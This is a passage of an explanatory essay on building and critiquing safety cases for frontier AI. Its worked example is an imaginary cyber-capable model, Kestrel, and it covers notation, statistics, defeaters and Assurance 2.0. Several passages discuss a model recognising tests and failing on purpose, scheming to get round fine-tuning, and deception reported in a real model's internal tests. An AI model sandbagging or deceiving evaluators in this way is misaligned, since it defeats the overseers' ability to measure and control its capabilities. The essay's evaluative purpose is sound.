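Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) consists of claims, evidence, and arguments, which give the reason for each inference step. Goemans and colleagues mainly use two kinds of argument. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, for example the risk from all cyberattacks into the risk from each type, on the assumption that the parts are complete. *Substitution* replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check, such as performance on a test in place of performance in a real attack. This assumes that the test is a fair stand-in. In their template, the researchers write each assumption down as a "side-claim" next to the argument that needs it.

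A small piece of Kestrel's case looks like this in CAE:

- Claim: Kestrel 1.0, used through the API, cannot help a novice break into a power grid's control network.
- Argument (substitution): it fails on simulated networks, which stand in for real ones.
- Side-claim: the simulated networks are no harder to attack than real ones.
- Sub-claim: Kestrel failed in every trial.
- Evidence: the trial logs.

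Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six kinds of element, and its diagrams use different connectors for the support and the context of a goal. The same piece of the case becomes:

- Goal: Kestrel cannot help a novice break into a power grid's control network.
- Context: Kestrel 1.0, used through the API.
- Strategy: argue from failure on simulated networks.
- Justification: nobody can safely run the test on a working grid.
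- Assumption: the simulated networks are no harder to attack than real ones.
- Sub-goal: Kestrel failed in every trial.
- Solution: the trial logs.

GSN is well established in older industries. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. They also use GSN for their own frontier AI example. It starts from the goal that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with separate arguments about deceptive models and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. For each danger, the diagram covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

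Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers can read it more easily. GSN's advantage is that it has separate slots for context and justification, so a reviewer soon notices when a writer has left one empty. AISI considers the choice between notations another open problem. For a critic, that choice probably matters less than whether the assumption about the simulated networks has its own line. If the writer buries it in a paragraph about test methods, many readers will miss it in either notation.

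Buhl and colleagues note that "argument" means a single link in CAE, whereas GSN writers use it for the whole hierarchy of claims. Calling the single link an "inference step" avoids the ambiguity.

### The Kestrel case in full

Kestrel's developer draws its main evidence from 3,000 trials in which testers try and fail to use Kestrel to take over simulated control networks of the kind that run power grids and waterworks. In each trial, a tester with the skills of a data analyst targets one of 30 networks. The tester plays what the template calls a technical non-expert, someone with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend.

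The table gives all the claims. "Such attempts" in C5 are the ones that C4 describes.

| No. | Claim | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | In the twelve months after release, the chance that Kestrel's help causes a cyberattack that kills 1,000 or more people is below 1 in 10 million | C2, C3 |
| C2 | The part of that chance that comes from known methods of attack is below 1 in 20 million | C4, C5, C6 |
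| C3 | The part that comes from new methods of attack is below 1 in 20 million | C12, C13 |
| C4 | Of attack attempts that would fail without Kestrel, its help turns fewer than 1 in 1,000 into successes | C7 to C11 |
| C5 | Attackers make at most 100 such attempts during the year | A forecast by outside experts |
| C6 | Fewer than 1 in 2 million of the resulting successes kill 1,000 or more people | A study of past attacks |
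| C7 | Kestrel's help led to success in none of 3,000 trials | Trial logs |
| C8 | The trials were independent of one another | The test plan: 30 networks, 100 trials on each |
| C9 | The simulated networks are no harder to attack than real ones | A review by engineers who defend real networks |
| C10 | The testers got as much out of Kestrel as a real attacker could | A report on the prompts, tools and extra training they tried |
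| C11 | Kestrel helps skilled attackers no more than it helped the testers | Expert judgement |
| C12 | Monitoring would reveal a new kind of attack before it killed 1,000 people | The monitoring plan |
| C13 | The company would then cut off access soon enough to prevent those deaths | The emergency plan and a rehearsal |

The numbered claims still leave out why each group is supposed to establish the claim above it. The developer writes those reasons separately:

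- **R1, from C2 and C3 to C1.** An attack either uses known methods or it does not, so no attack falls outside the two groups. Two risks that are each below 1 in 20 million add up to less than 1 in 10 million.
- **R2, from C4, C5 and C6 to C2.** Multiplying the number of attempts by the success rate and by the share of successes that kill 1,000 people gives the expected number of such disasters in a year. The chance of at least one cannot be higher than that number.
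- **R3, from C7 to C11 to C4.** A clean run of 3,000 independent trials puts the success rate in the tests below about 1 in 1,000. C9, C10 and C11 justify applying that rate to real attackers.
- **R4, from C12 and C13 to C3.** A new kind of attack would take time to kill 1,000 people, so a company that spots the first signs and acts on them can prevent most disasters.

The reasons differ widely in strength. R1 is true by definition, because the developer has split attacks into one group and everything outside it. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks the same way and accept without evidence that the division is complete. But the second group includes attacks nobody has thought of yet, and no one can design a test for those. R4 is a guess about how such attacks would unfold, and someone who thinks a new method could kill thousands on its first use should reject R4.

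Finally, the developer lists the events that would void the case and the claim each would undermine. If the weights leave the developer's servers, C13 fails because the developer can no longer cut off access. If customers gain the right to retrain the model, the evidence for C10 is out of date. If monitoring detects more than 100 serious attempts, C5 is false. If a repeat of the 3,000 trials produces even one success, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 1.6 in 1,000 and C4 loses its support.

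Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers track indicators of this kind after release. For example, if a case relies on a model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should measure how often the released model refuses them.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

If Kestrel's help leads to success in a share *p* of trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p* to get the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest success rate still reasonably consistent with seeing no successes. The bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 trials, it is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

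That is a bound on one attempt in a test, while C1 is about deaths in the world over a year. R2 connects them by multiplication:

100 attempts × 1/1,000 × 1/2,000,000 = 1/20,000,000

The first two factors allow for 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. The limit in C2 is two million times lower, and C6 has to account for the entire difference. The 3,000 trials provide no evidence about C6, because C6 concerns what happens after an attack succeeds.

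The same rule applies to the evidence for C6, which is a study of past attacks. To show from past attacks alone that fewer than 1 in 2 million successful ones kill 1,000 people, the developer would need records of about 6 million successful attacks on this kind of target, none of them that deadly. It is hard to imagine that so many records exist. The developer could instead argue from engineering, for example that operators can run a waterworks by hand when its computers fail. That might be a good argument, but it would need its own claims and evidence, and it would probably not produce a figure like 1 in 2 million.

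C5 is fragile for a different reason. One person with an AI agent could launch hundreds of attempts overnight, while a human team might spend weeks on one. At 1,000 attempts a year, the risk in C2 is ten times the limit. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template measures how far a model raises an attacker's skill, and call for a framework that also covers larger or more frequent attacks.

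C8 may undermine most of the statistical evidence. The developer ran 100 trials on each of 30 networks. If Kestrel lacks knowledge that a particular network requires, it will fail all 100 trials there, and the last 99 failures add little information. For predicting how it would do on a new network, the effective sample size may be closer to 30 than to 3,000, so its success rate could be as high as 3/30, or 1 in 10. At that rate, C6 would have to set the rate of deadly attacks below 1 in 200 million successes for C2 to remain true.

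More trials can't fix this. Suppose there were only one attempt a year and any success killed 1,000 people. To get below 1 in 10 million by testing alone, the developer would need 30 million clean trials. At ten minutes each, a thousand machines could finish them in about seven months, which a rich company might manage. The developer would then know very precisely how Kestrel performs on simulated networks, but no more than before about whether those networks resemble real ones (C9), whether attackers have better techniques than the testers (C10), or whether an expert could do more with the model than a data analyst (C11).

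A critic should therefore spend her time on C5, C6 and C8 to C11, and leave the count of failed trials to whoever audits the logs. Even if the company reports the 3,000 trials honestly, it could still be far from establishing C1.

Doubts about individual claims also accumulate. Goemans and colleagues treat every claim in their template as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. Apart from the trial count, Kestrel's case relies on eight claims that are partly matters of judgement (C5, C6 and C8 to C13). If the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 66 per cent sure that all eight hold. The developer therefore can't use this argument to assert C1 with much confidence. This doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance of disaster, since the real risk might be tiny even if several claims are false.

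Goemans and colleagues could fairly say that this is why they avoided a number. A board might well remember "1 in 10 million" and forget that it depends on C6. But a developer that claims only "no unacceptable cyber risk" makes the same leap from simulated networks to deaths, without giving critics figures to judge how large that leap is. The number seems worth having as long as the developer marks C5 and C6 as guesses. If the developer is unwilling to defend those guesses, it should weaken C1.

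### Common faults and how to repair them

**Vague claims.** A first draft might say that "Kestrel poses minimal cyber risk". C1 is a more precise version. A developer that prefers to avoid probabilities could instead write "Kestrel does not enable a technical non-expert to find flaws in infrastructure software as well as someone with a year's professional experience." Anyone with the right volunteers could test that. Lee and colleagues give "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments" as a sample top-level claim, but describe such claims as placeholders for more specific ones below. A vague top-level claim does little harm if the writer defines its terms one level down.

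Vagueness is harder to notice in comparisons. "Kestrel is at least as safe as the previous version" doesn't specify which measure counts, how large a difference the tests could miss, or whether the previous version was safe. If each release can score up to two percentage points worse than the last without counting as a decline, Kestrel could be twenty points worse than the original ten releases later. A better claim would be "On the 3,000 trials, Kestrel 1.1 succeeds no more often than version 1.0, for which the company has an accepted safety case." Comparing every release with version 1.0 keeps small declines from accumulating unnoticed.

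**Compliance in place of safety.** "The company ran every test in its safety framework, and Kestrel stayed below every threshold" may be true without establishing C1, because the thresholds may be too high. The developer can fix this by using compliance only for claims it supports. Goemans and colleagues accept adherence to outside testing guidelines as indirect evidence that testers elicited a model's best performance, which in Kestrel's case supports C10. The developer would still need to claim separately that a model below the thresholds is too weak to enable a severe attack, and give a reason for believing it.

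Feakins and colleagues object that the published template doesn't explain why its evidence establishes its claim about new kinds of cyberattack. The claim rests directly on three pieces of evidence: a monitoring arrangement, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. All three concern what the company will do once a new attack has appeared, so they show that the risk is low only if people would notice the attack in time and the company would act.

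Goemans and colleagues acknowledge both problems, noting that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. But the template records these as doubts about a step without ever spelling out the reasoning behind that step. Kestrel's case fixes this by writing the two unstated beliefs as claims C12 and C13 and explaining in R4 how they are supposed to limit the risk. The repaired version looks weaker than the original because readers can now see that neither claim comes with a figure anywhere near 1 in 20 million.

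The claim "Kestrel cannot take over a control network" has an undefined scope because it leaves out the version, the tools and the date. If a user later succeeds with some new piece of software, the company could say that the claim never covered it, and nobody could prove otherwise. The company can fix this by writing the limits into the claim: "Until 30 June next year, Kestrel 1.0 cannot take over any of the 30 test networks when used through the API with any publicly available tool." It can then no longer use the user's software as an excuse, and it will have to think harder about what people might build.

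Some writers of safety cases don't control the whole system they are writing about. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on another company's model, which the supplier may change without notice. A hospital that builds an assistant on such a model can test it in March and be running something different by May. The hospital can honestly claim that the assistant is safe with the model version it tested, but not that it will be safe for a year. It can add that any update by the supplier voids the safety case until the hospital has repeated the tests.

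## Finding weak steps with defeaters and eliminative argumentation

Kestrel's safety case has thirteen numbered claims and four written reasons, so a critic can say exactly which step she doubts. But the numbering doesn't help her decide where to look first, or require the developer to look for problems before she does. Safety engineers use *defeaters* for both purposes. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or inference step. Anyone working on the case can attach one to the argument, investigate it and record the result.

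### Three kinds of defeater

The term comes from philosophical work on defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion that seemed well supported. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, a conference paper from 2013, applied the idea to safety arguments, citing the epistemologist John Pollock among others. They illustrate it with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, which a critic can attack in three ways:

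- A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim. Tweety is a penguin, so Tweety can't fly.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is a bat, so the premise that Tweety is a bird is false.
- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the inference step. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still too young to do so. The premise is true, and the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses an older classification with only rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A separate category for bad evidence seems useful for AI, where so many disputes are about tests.

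Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because every statement in the document may be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds invented details to the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. One claim is that no new type of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection. This claim is used to support the conclusion that a new attack carried out with AI would not do so either. A critic could accept the historical record and still object that AI might let an attack spread faster than any past attack.

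### Raising doubts and removing them

In eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows only as people remove reasons for doubting it, whereas most safety cases build up support for the claim. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon in 1620. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, a successful test adds confidence only if it removes a particular doubt.

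The procedure goes like this:

1. For each claim, look for counterexamples. For each piece of evidence, look for reasons why it might be wrong. For each inference step, look for conditions under which it would fail.
2. Try to remove each doubt with evidence or argument, and then look for doubts about that evidence.
3. Stop when no further doubt seems credible, and mark the place.
4. List the doubts that remain.

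Goodenough and colleagues apply eliminative argumentation to the claim that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and the logs of user trials record no errors. An ordinary safety case would stop there, but eliminative argumentation also examines reasons to doubt this evidence. The experts may have reviewed an old version of the design, or done it carelessly. The logs may be inaccurate. There may have been too few trials, or the users or the conditions may have been untypical. In the example, the engineers remove the first four doubts. Nobody has shown that the users and conditions were typical, so those two doubts stay on the record.

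An inference step that is true by definition doesn't need to be searched for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a marker for such steps, "Is OK". In Kestrel's case, the split into known and new methods of attack (R1) would get this marker.

BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems, used eliminative induction for a safety certification in 2018. The company's own impression was that the method made the case "more honest". Auditors accepted the 2018 case, but they had also accepted all six cases the company prepared by other means between 2010 and 2016, so their acceptance can't show that the new method finds more flaws.

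### When Assurance 2.0 lets a doubt stand

Goodenough and colleagues let engineers decide which remaining doubts deserve more work. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set a stricter standard in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which makes a systematic search for defeaters part of writing the case. The finished argument must be *indefeasible*, meaning its writers are confident that no credible new information would change their judgement.

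*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method in which the writers of a safety case first build a positive argument for safety and then attach doubts to it. A doubt can start out as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The writers investigate it and either dismiss it or refine it into a specific defeater. Each claim is true, false or unsupported. While a doubt remains open, the claim it targets and every claim above it count as unsupported.

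This rule is harsh on the developer, since a critic can delay the case without proving anything. Even when investigation confirms a defeater, the claims above it usually become unsupported rather than false, because the failure of one argument for safety doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

The developer can deal with a defeater in three ways:

- refute it, with a separate argument that has evidence of its own;
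- change the system or the safety case so that the defeater no longer applies;
- accept it as a residual risk, with a written justification that the risk is tolerable given its likelihood and its impact.

Bloomfield and Rushby later described the standard for acceptance as "negligible risk". In ordinary usage, a residual doubt is any defeater that nobody has removed or shown to be harmless and that the decision-maker knowingly accepts, so it can pose more than negligible risk. A board can still release a model with such a doubt outstanding, but under Assurance 2.0 it can't also call the safety case complete.

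Acceptance is open to abuse because once the developer accepts a doubt, the method treats it as false, and the claims above it can count as true again. A paragraph of justification therefore has the same effect on the top-level claim as a successful experiment.

The writers can keep refuted defeaters in the document as commentary. Bloomfield and colleagues report disagreement about whether reviewers should see them. One colleague holds that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", and the software that supports the method can hide the refuted defeaters. They would be among the most useful parts of the document for an outside critic, who could see whether the developer had already considered her objection and how good the answer was.

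### Six doubts about Kestrel

The table applies the procedure to C4, the claim that Kestrel's help turns fewer than 1 in 1,000 failing attack attempts into successes. It also applies it to the support for C4, which consists of the 3,000 failed trials (C7), the claims about their quality (C8 to C11) and the step from the trials to real attackers (R3). The model and the responses are both imaginary.

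| No. | Doubt | Kind and target | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | The scoring program recorded some successful attacks as failures | Undermines the logs behind C7 | Two people reread all 3,000 logs and find no success | Removed |
| D2 | Kestrel's training data included descriptions of the test networks | Undermines the logs behind C7 | Such knowledge would have helped Kestrel, and it failed anyway | Removed, with a link to D5 |
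| D3 | The testers got too little out of the model | Rebuts C10 | An outside team repeats all the trials with better tools and extra training, without success | Removed |
| D4 | Customers will connect Kestrel to tools that did not exist during the tests | Rebuts C10 for later months | A forecast of the next year's improvements | Open |
| D5 | Kestrel recognises the simulated networks as tests and fails on purpose | Undercuts R3 | A search of the transcripts finds no mention of tests | Open |
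| D6 | Repeated trials on one network add little new information | Rebuts C8 | None, because the doubt is correct | Confirmed |

Removing D3 is expensive because it takes many trials. If the outside team had repeated only 300 trials and seen no successes, the result would have shown only that the success rate was below about 1 in 100, which is ten times the limit in C4.

D2 concerns test contamination, a familiar problem with AI benchmarks, where a model scores well because it has seen the answers. In an inability argument, however, a model that has read about the network and still can't break in is better evidence of weakness than one that fails without having read about it. But reading about the network could also help Kestrel recognise that it is in a test. The developer should therefore connect D2 to D5 in the record, or a reader may think the contamination is harmless.

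D4 resembles an example from Bloomfield and colleagues. An electrician argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring all work. Someone objects that any of them could soon fail, which reveals that nobody had decided whether "OK" meant working today or working for years. C10 has the same gap, because the testers may have matched real attackers on the day of release, but C1 covers twelve months. Kestrel's developer could allow a margin for better tools, as Buhl and colleagues do in their sketch, but it would then need to defend the size of the margin, and a forecast of what strangers will build is weak support. Cutting the period in C1 to three months might be better.

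D5 is the most damaging, and some arithmetic shows why. Bloomfield and colleagues advise asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure is

log [ *P*(evidence | claim true) / *P*(evidence | claim false) ]

If the ratio is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero and the evidence does nothing for the claim.

Suppose Kestrel's true success rate is 1 in 10,000 if C4 is true and 1 in 500 if C4 is false. If the trials are independent, the chance of 3,000 straight failures is about 74 per cent when C4 is true and 0.25 per cent when it is false. The ratio is about 300, so the failures are strong evidence for C4. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a Kestrel capable enough to make C4 false would also recognise every test and fail on purpose. The chance of 3,000 failures when C4 is false rises to about 10 per cent, and the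 ratio drops to about 7. More trials would hardly help, because the ratio can never exceed 10. The developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as trials that the model can't tell from real use. Transcripts that don't mention tests are only slight evidence that the model didn't recognise them, since a model might not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

D6 is right because the trials cover only 30 networks. The developer would need something like one trial on each of 3,000 networks.

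C4 therefore loses its support, and so do C2 and C1, which depend on it. Any one of the three remaining doubts would have been enough. C3, the claim about new kinds of attack, keeps whatever support it had because it rests on monitoring and the emergency plan. Nobody has shown that Kestrel can take over a power grid, but the developer no longer has an argument that it can't.

The developer can't justify accepting D5 as a residual risk. The limit in C1 is 1 in 10 million a year, and the developer has no reason to think deliberate failure is unlikely enough to be negligible against that limit.

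### Counting the doubts

Goodenough and colleagues summarise the state of a claim as *i*|*n*, where *n* is the number of doubts and *i* the number removed. The keypad claim scores 4|6, and C4 scores 3|6. They insist that the score is not a fraction and has little to do with the probability that the claim is true, but a busy executive is likely to read it as a fraction anyway.

The score depends on what the writer counts as one doubt. Suppose a team has removed 8 of 10 doubts, then splits one of the eight into 91 trivial doubts that it can also answer. The score rises to 98 of 100, but the system is no safer. Kestrel's developer could do this unintentionally. D1 is a doubt about 3,000 logs, and if the developer lists each log as a separate doubt, 3|6 becomes 3,002|3,005.

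*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016), a NASA report, traces the notation to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who gave it a different meaning. Cohen imagined researchers in a field ordering their tests, starting with the circumstances most likely to expose a false hypothesis. Each test repeats all the earlier variations and adds a new one. To find out whether bees can tell colours apart, for instance, a scientist might vary the shape of the food source, then the shape and the smell. A hypothesis with a score of 4|6 has passed the fourth test and therefore the first three as well.

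Cohen's scores are ranks, so a hypothesis at 4|6 has better support than one at 3|6 in the same field, but not by any particular amount, and the scores can't be added. When engineers count removed doubts, a 4 could mean any four of the six, including the four least important. Cohen rejected counting passed trials, partly because some circumstances can matter much more than others. For example, whether a bird is mating is probably a better guide to its plumage than the temperature is. Graydon recommends that the engineers' count get a different name, and that its supporters tell regulators and developers that its validity still needs careful study.

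In Cohen's version, repeating a test may expose an error in the earlier result, but it also can't raise the rank, because it doesn't show that the hypothesis holds in a new kind of circumstance. Kestrel's 100 trials per network have a similar problem.

Goodenough and colleagues partly answer the splitting problem. They say the denominator "is not so interesting" and that readers should look at the doubts that remain. Splitting answered doubts doesn't change the number remaining, which is 2 whether the score is 8|10 or 98|100. But a writer can reduce that number by merging doubts. For example, "the users were untypical" and "the conditions were untypical" could become "the trials were unrepresentative", which turns two remaining doubts into one. It is safer to list the remaining doubts, with a sentence on what would follow if each turned out to be right.

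### Probabilities in place of counts

An alternative is to estimate the probability of each claim and combine the estimates. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small, seven-component fragment of the cyber case. To be 95 per cent confident in the fragment's main claim, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in every component. They doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future, such as whether executives would take a profitable model offline.

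They used two methods from Assurance 2.0. One multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the doubts are independent. The other adds up the doubts and works even if they are related. Multiplying gave the earlier figure of about 66 per cent for Kestrel's eight judgement-based claims. Adding eight doubts of 5 per cent each gives a total doubt of at most 40 per cent, so confidence is at least 60 per cent. If the doubts overlapped completely, so that the eight claims were either all true or all false, confidence would be 95 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how the doubts are related, which is itself a matter of judgement.

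Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), they wrote that the calculations always produce very low confidence at the top and take almost no account of the argument's shape. Their new method depends on why a step has several claims under it. If engineers test a program and also analyse its code, each check can catch faults that the other misses, so confidence in the conclusion can be higher than either check would justify alone. This correction is sensible, but it won't help C4, because realistic networks (C9) don't make up for poor tools (C10), and neither makes up for testers who are less skilled than real attackers (C11).

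Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that words mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, with disastrous results. They concede that numbers did harm in the *Challenger* disaster, where managers relied on quantified estimates of risk while engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby give numbers a secondary role, using them to compare parts of an argument and decide where to focus effort.

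### Language models as critics

Finding defeaters is slow work for experts, so researchers have tried using language models for some of it. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes using them to find defeaters in assurance cases, and the evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo also covers this task. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) described practical experience with such tools to a group of software certification specialists.

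A language model can easily produce plausible doubts, so the number it produces is a poor measure of its worth. The share of real flaws it finds and the share of its output that is noise would be more informative. Noise creates work under Assurance 2.0, because each open doubt leaves a claim unsupported until somebody deals with it. If a model raised 200 objections to Kestrel, the developer's staff might spend a month on the easy ones, and *i*|*n* would then look very good even if the harder ones were still open.

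Barrett and colleagues instead used a language model to estimate how likely each doubt is to be right. They adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes forecasts, sees a summary of the group's answers and then revises. Their 50 "experts" were all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers varied less between rounds.

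As a check, the panel forecast 100 events from questions posted on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the site's human forecasters' and, on this set, better calibrated, meaning they were closer to how often the events happened. The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

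Then the panel assessed eight defeaters from the cyber template. The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times.

| Defeater | Estimated chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5 |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% ± 6 |
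| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% ± 4 |
| The developer cannot see all later enhancements | 62% ± 7 |
| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

Barrett and colleagues rightly take the small spread between runs as a sign of consistency. But fifty copies of one model share its errors, and they could repeat the same mistake ten times. The check on Metaculus also differs from the task, because a claim like "Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks" has no date on which somebody finds out whether it was true.

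The researchers wanted the estimates partly to help developers decide which doubts to tackle first, when considered alongside each doubt's effect on the argument and the work needed to resolve it. The table helps little with this, because seven of the eight estimates lie within 11 points of each other and most of the gaps are smaller than the spread between runs. Only the low estimate for scheming stands out, and it came from a model whose knowledge stopped in 2023. Three years later, OpenAI gave deception in internal tests as one of its reasons for not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. I expect a well-informed panel today would take the doubt about scheming more seriously.

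### When to stop, and who picks the doubts

Anyone can keep raising doubts indefinitely. The keypad review followed accepted practice, but someone could still ask whether the practice was any good and who accepted it. Goodenough and colleagues grant this, and reply that engineers always stop somewhere and the method only makes the stopping place visible. I think this is a good reply as long as the stopping places are in fact visible. Writing "no further credible doubts" next to C9 lets a critic dispute a decision that she couldn't have disputed if the team had made it silently.

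The worry about doubts that nobody has thought of is harder to answer. Rushby replies in *Indefeasible Assurance* that indefeasibility is a standard for justification rather than for knowledge. Only an omniscient being could rule out every defeater, so the practical test is whether the writers can imagine any new information that would change their minds. That is fair to the writers, but a team with little imagination will pass more easily than an imaginative one. Checklists help somewhat. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts the defeaters found in published safety cases, but leaves the question of whether the taxonomy helps users to later work. A list drawn from older kinds of machine is unlikely to include D5, since a pump doesn't detect an inspection and change its behavior in response.

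A developer may also raise only the doubts it can answer. The Assurance 2.0 software makes this easy because it treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, so a team that never looks for problems can end up with a diagram that has no defeaters. This can happen even if the team is honest. Barrett and colleagues point to motivated reasoning, in which people who set out to show that their own system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is.

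One remedy is to write a *counter-case*, a full argument for the opposite conclusion, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends as a guard against confirmation bias. For Kestrel, the writer would argue as strongly as possible that the model can enable a deadly attack. She would spend little time on D1 and focus on D5 and the forecast of 100 attempts a year. Barrett and colleagues also want "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws. These red-teamers would need the power to keep a doubt open as well as to raise it, because otherwise the developer could immediately accept D5 as a residual risk.

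## Do written safety arguments help reviewers find mistakes?

Defeaters and counter-cases give critics a procedure, but critics who follow it may still miss errors. Proponents assume that checking a written argument exposes errors, but this has little empirical support, as Buhl and colleagues concede. The most direct test is a 2006 search for bad reasoning in three real safety cases.

### Forty-five fallacies in three safety cases

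Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, suspected that logical fallacies were common in safety arguments. They found eight public safety arguments and picked three that readers could follow without expert knowledge of the subject. Two came from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. One was for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically, and the other was a preliminary study for a safety case covering all of Eurocontrol's airspace. The third was a case that the Opalinus Clay, a Swiss rock formation, could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years.

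Two of the researchers independently read each argument, marked every step they thought faulty, and explained why. They then compared their notes and agreed on a list of faulty steps. The numbers in the "Both" column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
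| Whole airspace | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Some of the faults are easy to see once someone points them out. The vertical separation case gives four reasons for believing that the design of the flight crews' training is valid, but only one concerns validity. The other three state only that parts of the programme have a specification. In the whole-airspace case, one argument covers each region separately and omits what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Reviewers found these problems by reading, without flight data or tests of their own, which supports the idea that outsiders can check a written argument.

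The reviewers did much worse individually, and 37 of the 45 faults were spotted by only one of them. This is partly because they counted differently. Fifteen of the faults are the same bad inference repeated, which B marked every time and A stopped marking after a few. If that inference counts once, there are 31 distinct faults, of which A found 24, B found 12 and both found 5.

Greenwell and colleagues went no further with these figures, but they allow a rough estimate of what both reviewers missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. A found 5 of B's 12 faults, so A seems to catch about five-twelfths of whatever is there. If A's 24 faults are five-twelfths of the total, the total is

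24 × 12 / 5 ≈ 58

and about 27 faults escaped both reviewers. With only five shared faults, the estimate is very loose. It is too low if some faults are easier to spot than others, and too high if the reviewers tended to notice different things, which is possible because A had more experience with logic. Still, two careful readers of fairly short documents may well have missed almost half of the faults.

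The study also had no known list of faults to check the reviewers' findings against. The two reviewers decided together what counted as a fault, and after discussion they withdrew one of reviewer A's original objections to the Opalinus Clay case. They judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, so any of the 45 faults might have been harmless. No one reviewed the same material as a set of separate reports, so the study can't establish whether the structure of a safety case made the faults easier to find.

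### Diagrams, prose and formal logic

The Eurocontrol diagrams contained about four faults per page, and the Swiss text had one every eleven pages. The study does not show that diagrams either expose or encourage bad reasoning, because the documents also differ in subject, authors and maturity. Both Eurocontrol cases were preliminary, and both reviewers found the Swiss argument the most convincing of the three.

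Experts prefer different formats for safety arguments but have little data to support their preferences. Graydon reports in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that many authors favour one of the two graphical notations and others favour prose. Heavner and Holloway (2017) proposed two formats without diagrams, one of them a table, because some people find graphical notations difficult to read. A fair test would plant known errors in an argument, give it to similar groups of readers in different formats, and compare how many errors each group found and how long it took.

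Graydon suggests similar experiments to test a more ambitious idea, writing safety arguments in formal logic so that a computer can check them. He surveyed twenty papers that propose some version of this. Six claim or imply that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, and none offers substantial evidence.

None of the seven kinds of fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues found is strictly a matter of logical form, which is a reason to doubt that checking an argument's logic by computer would catch them. Graydon gives a fictional example: banks are next to rivers, the Desert Bank is a bank, and so a computer "proves" that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The computer checks the deduction correctly but can't detect that "bank" has two meanings. People therefore still have to read the argument, and Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies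 in System Safety Arguments*, describe that work as labour-intensive and dependent on expensive expertise.

### What practitioners report

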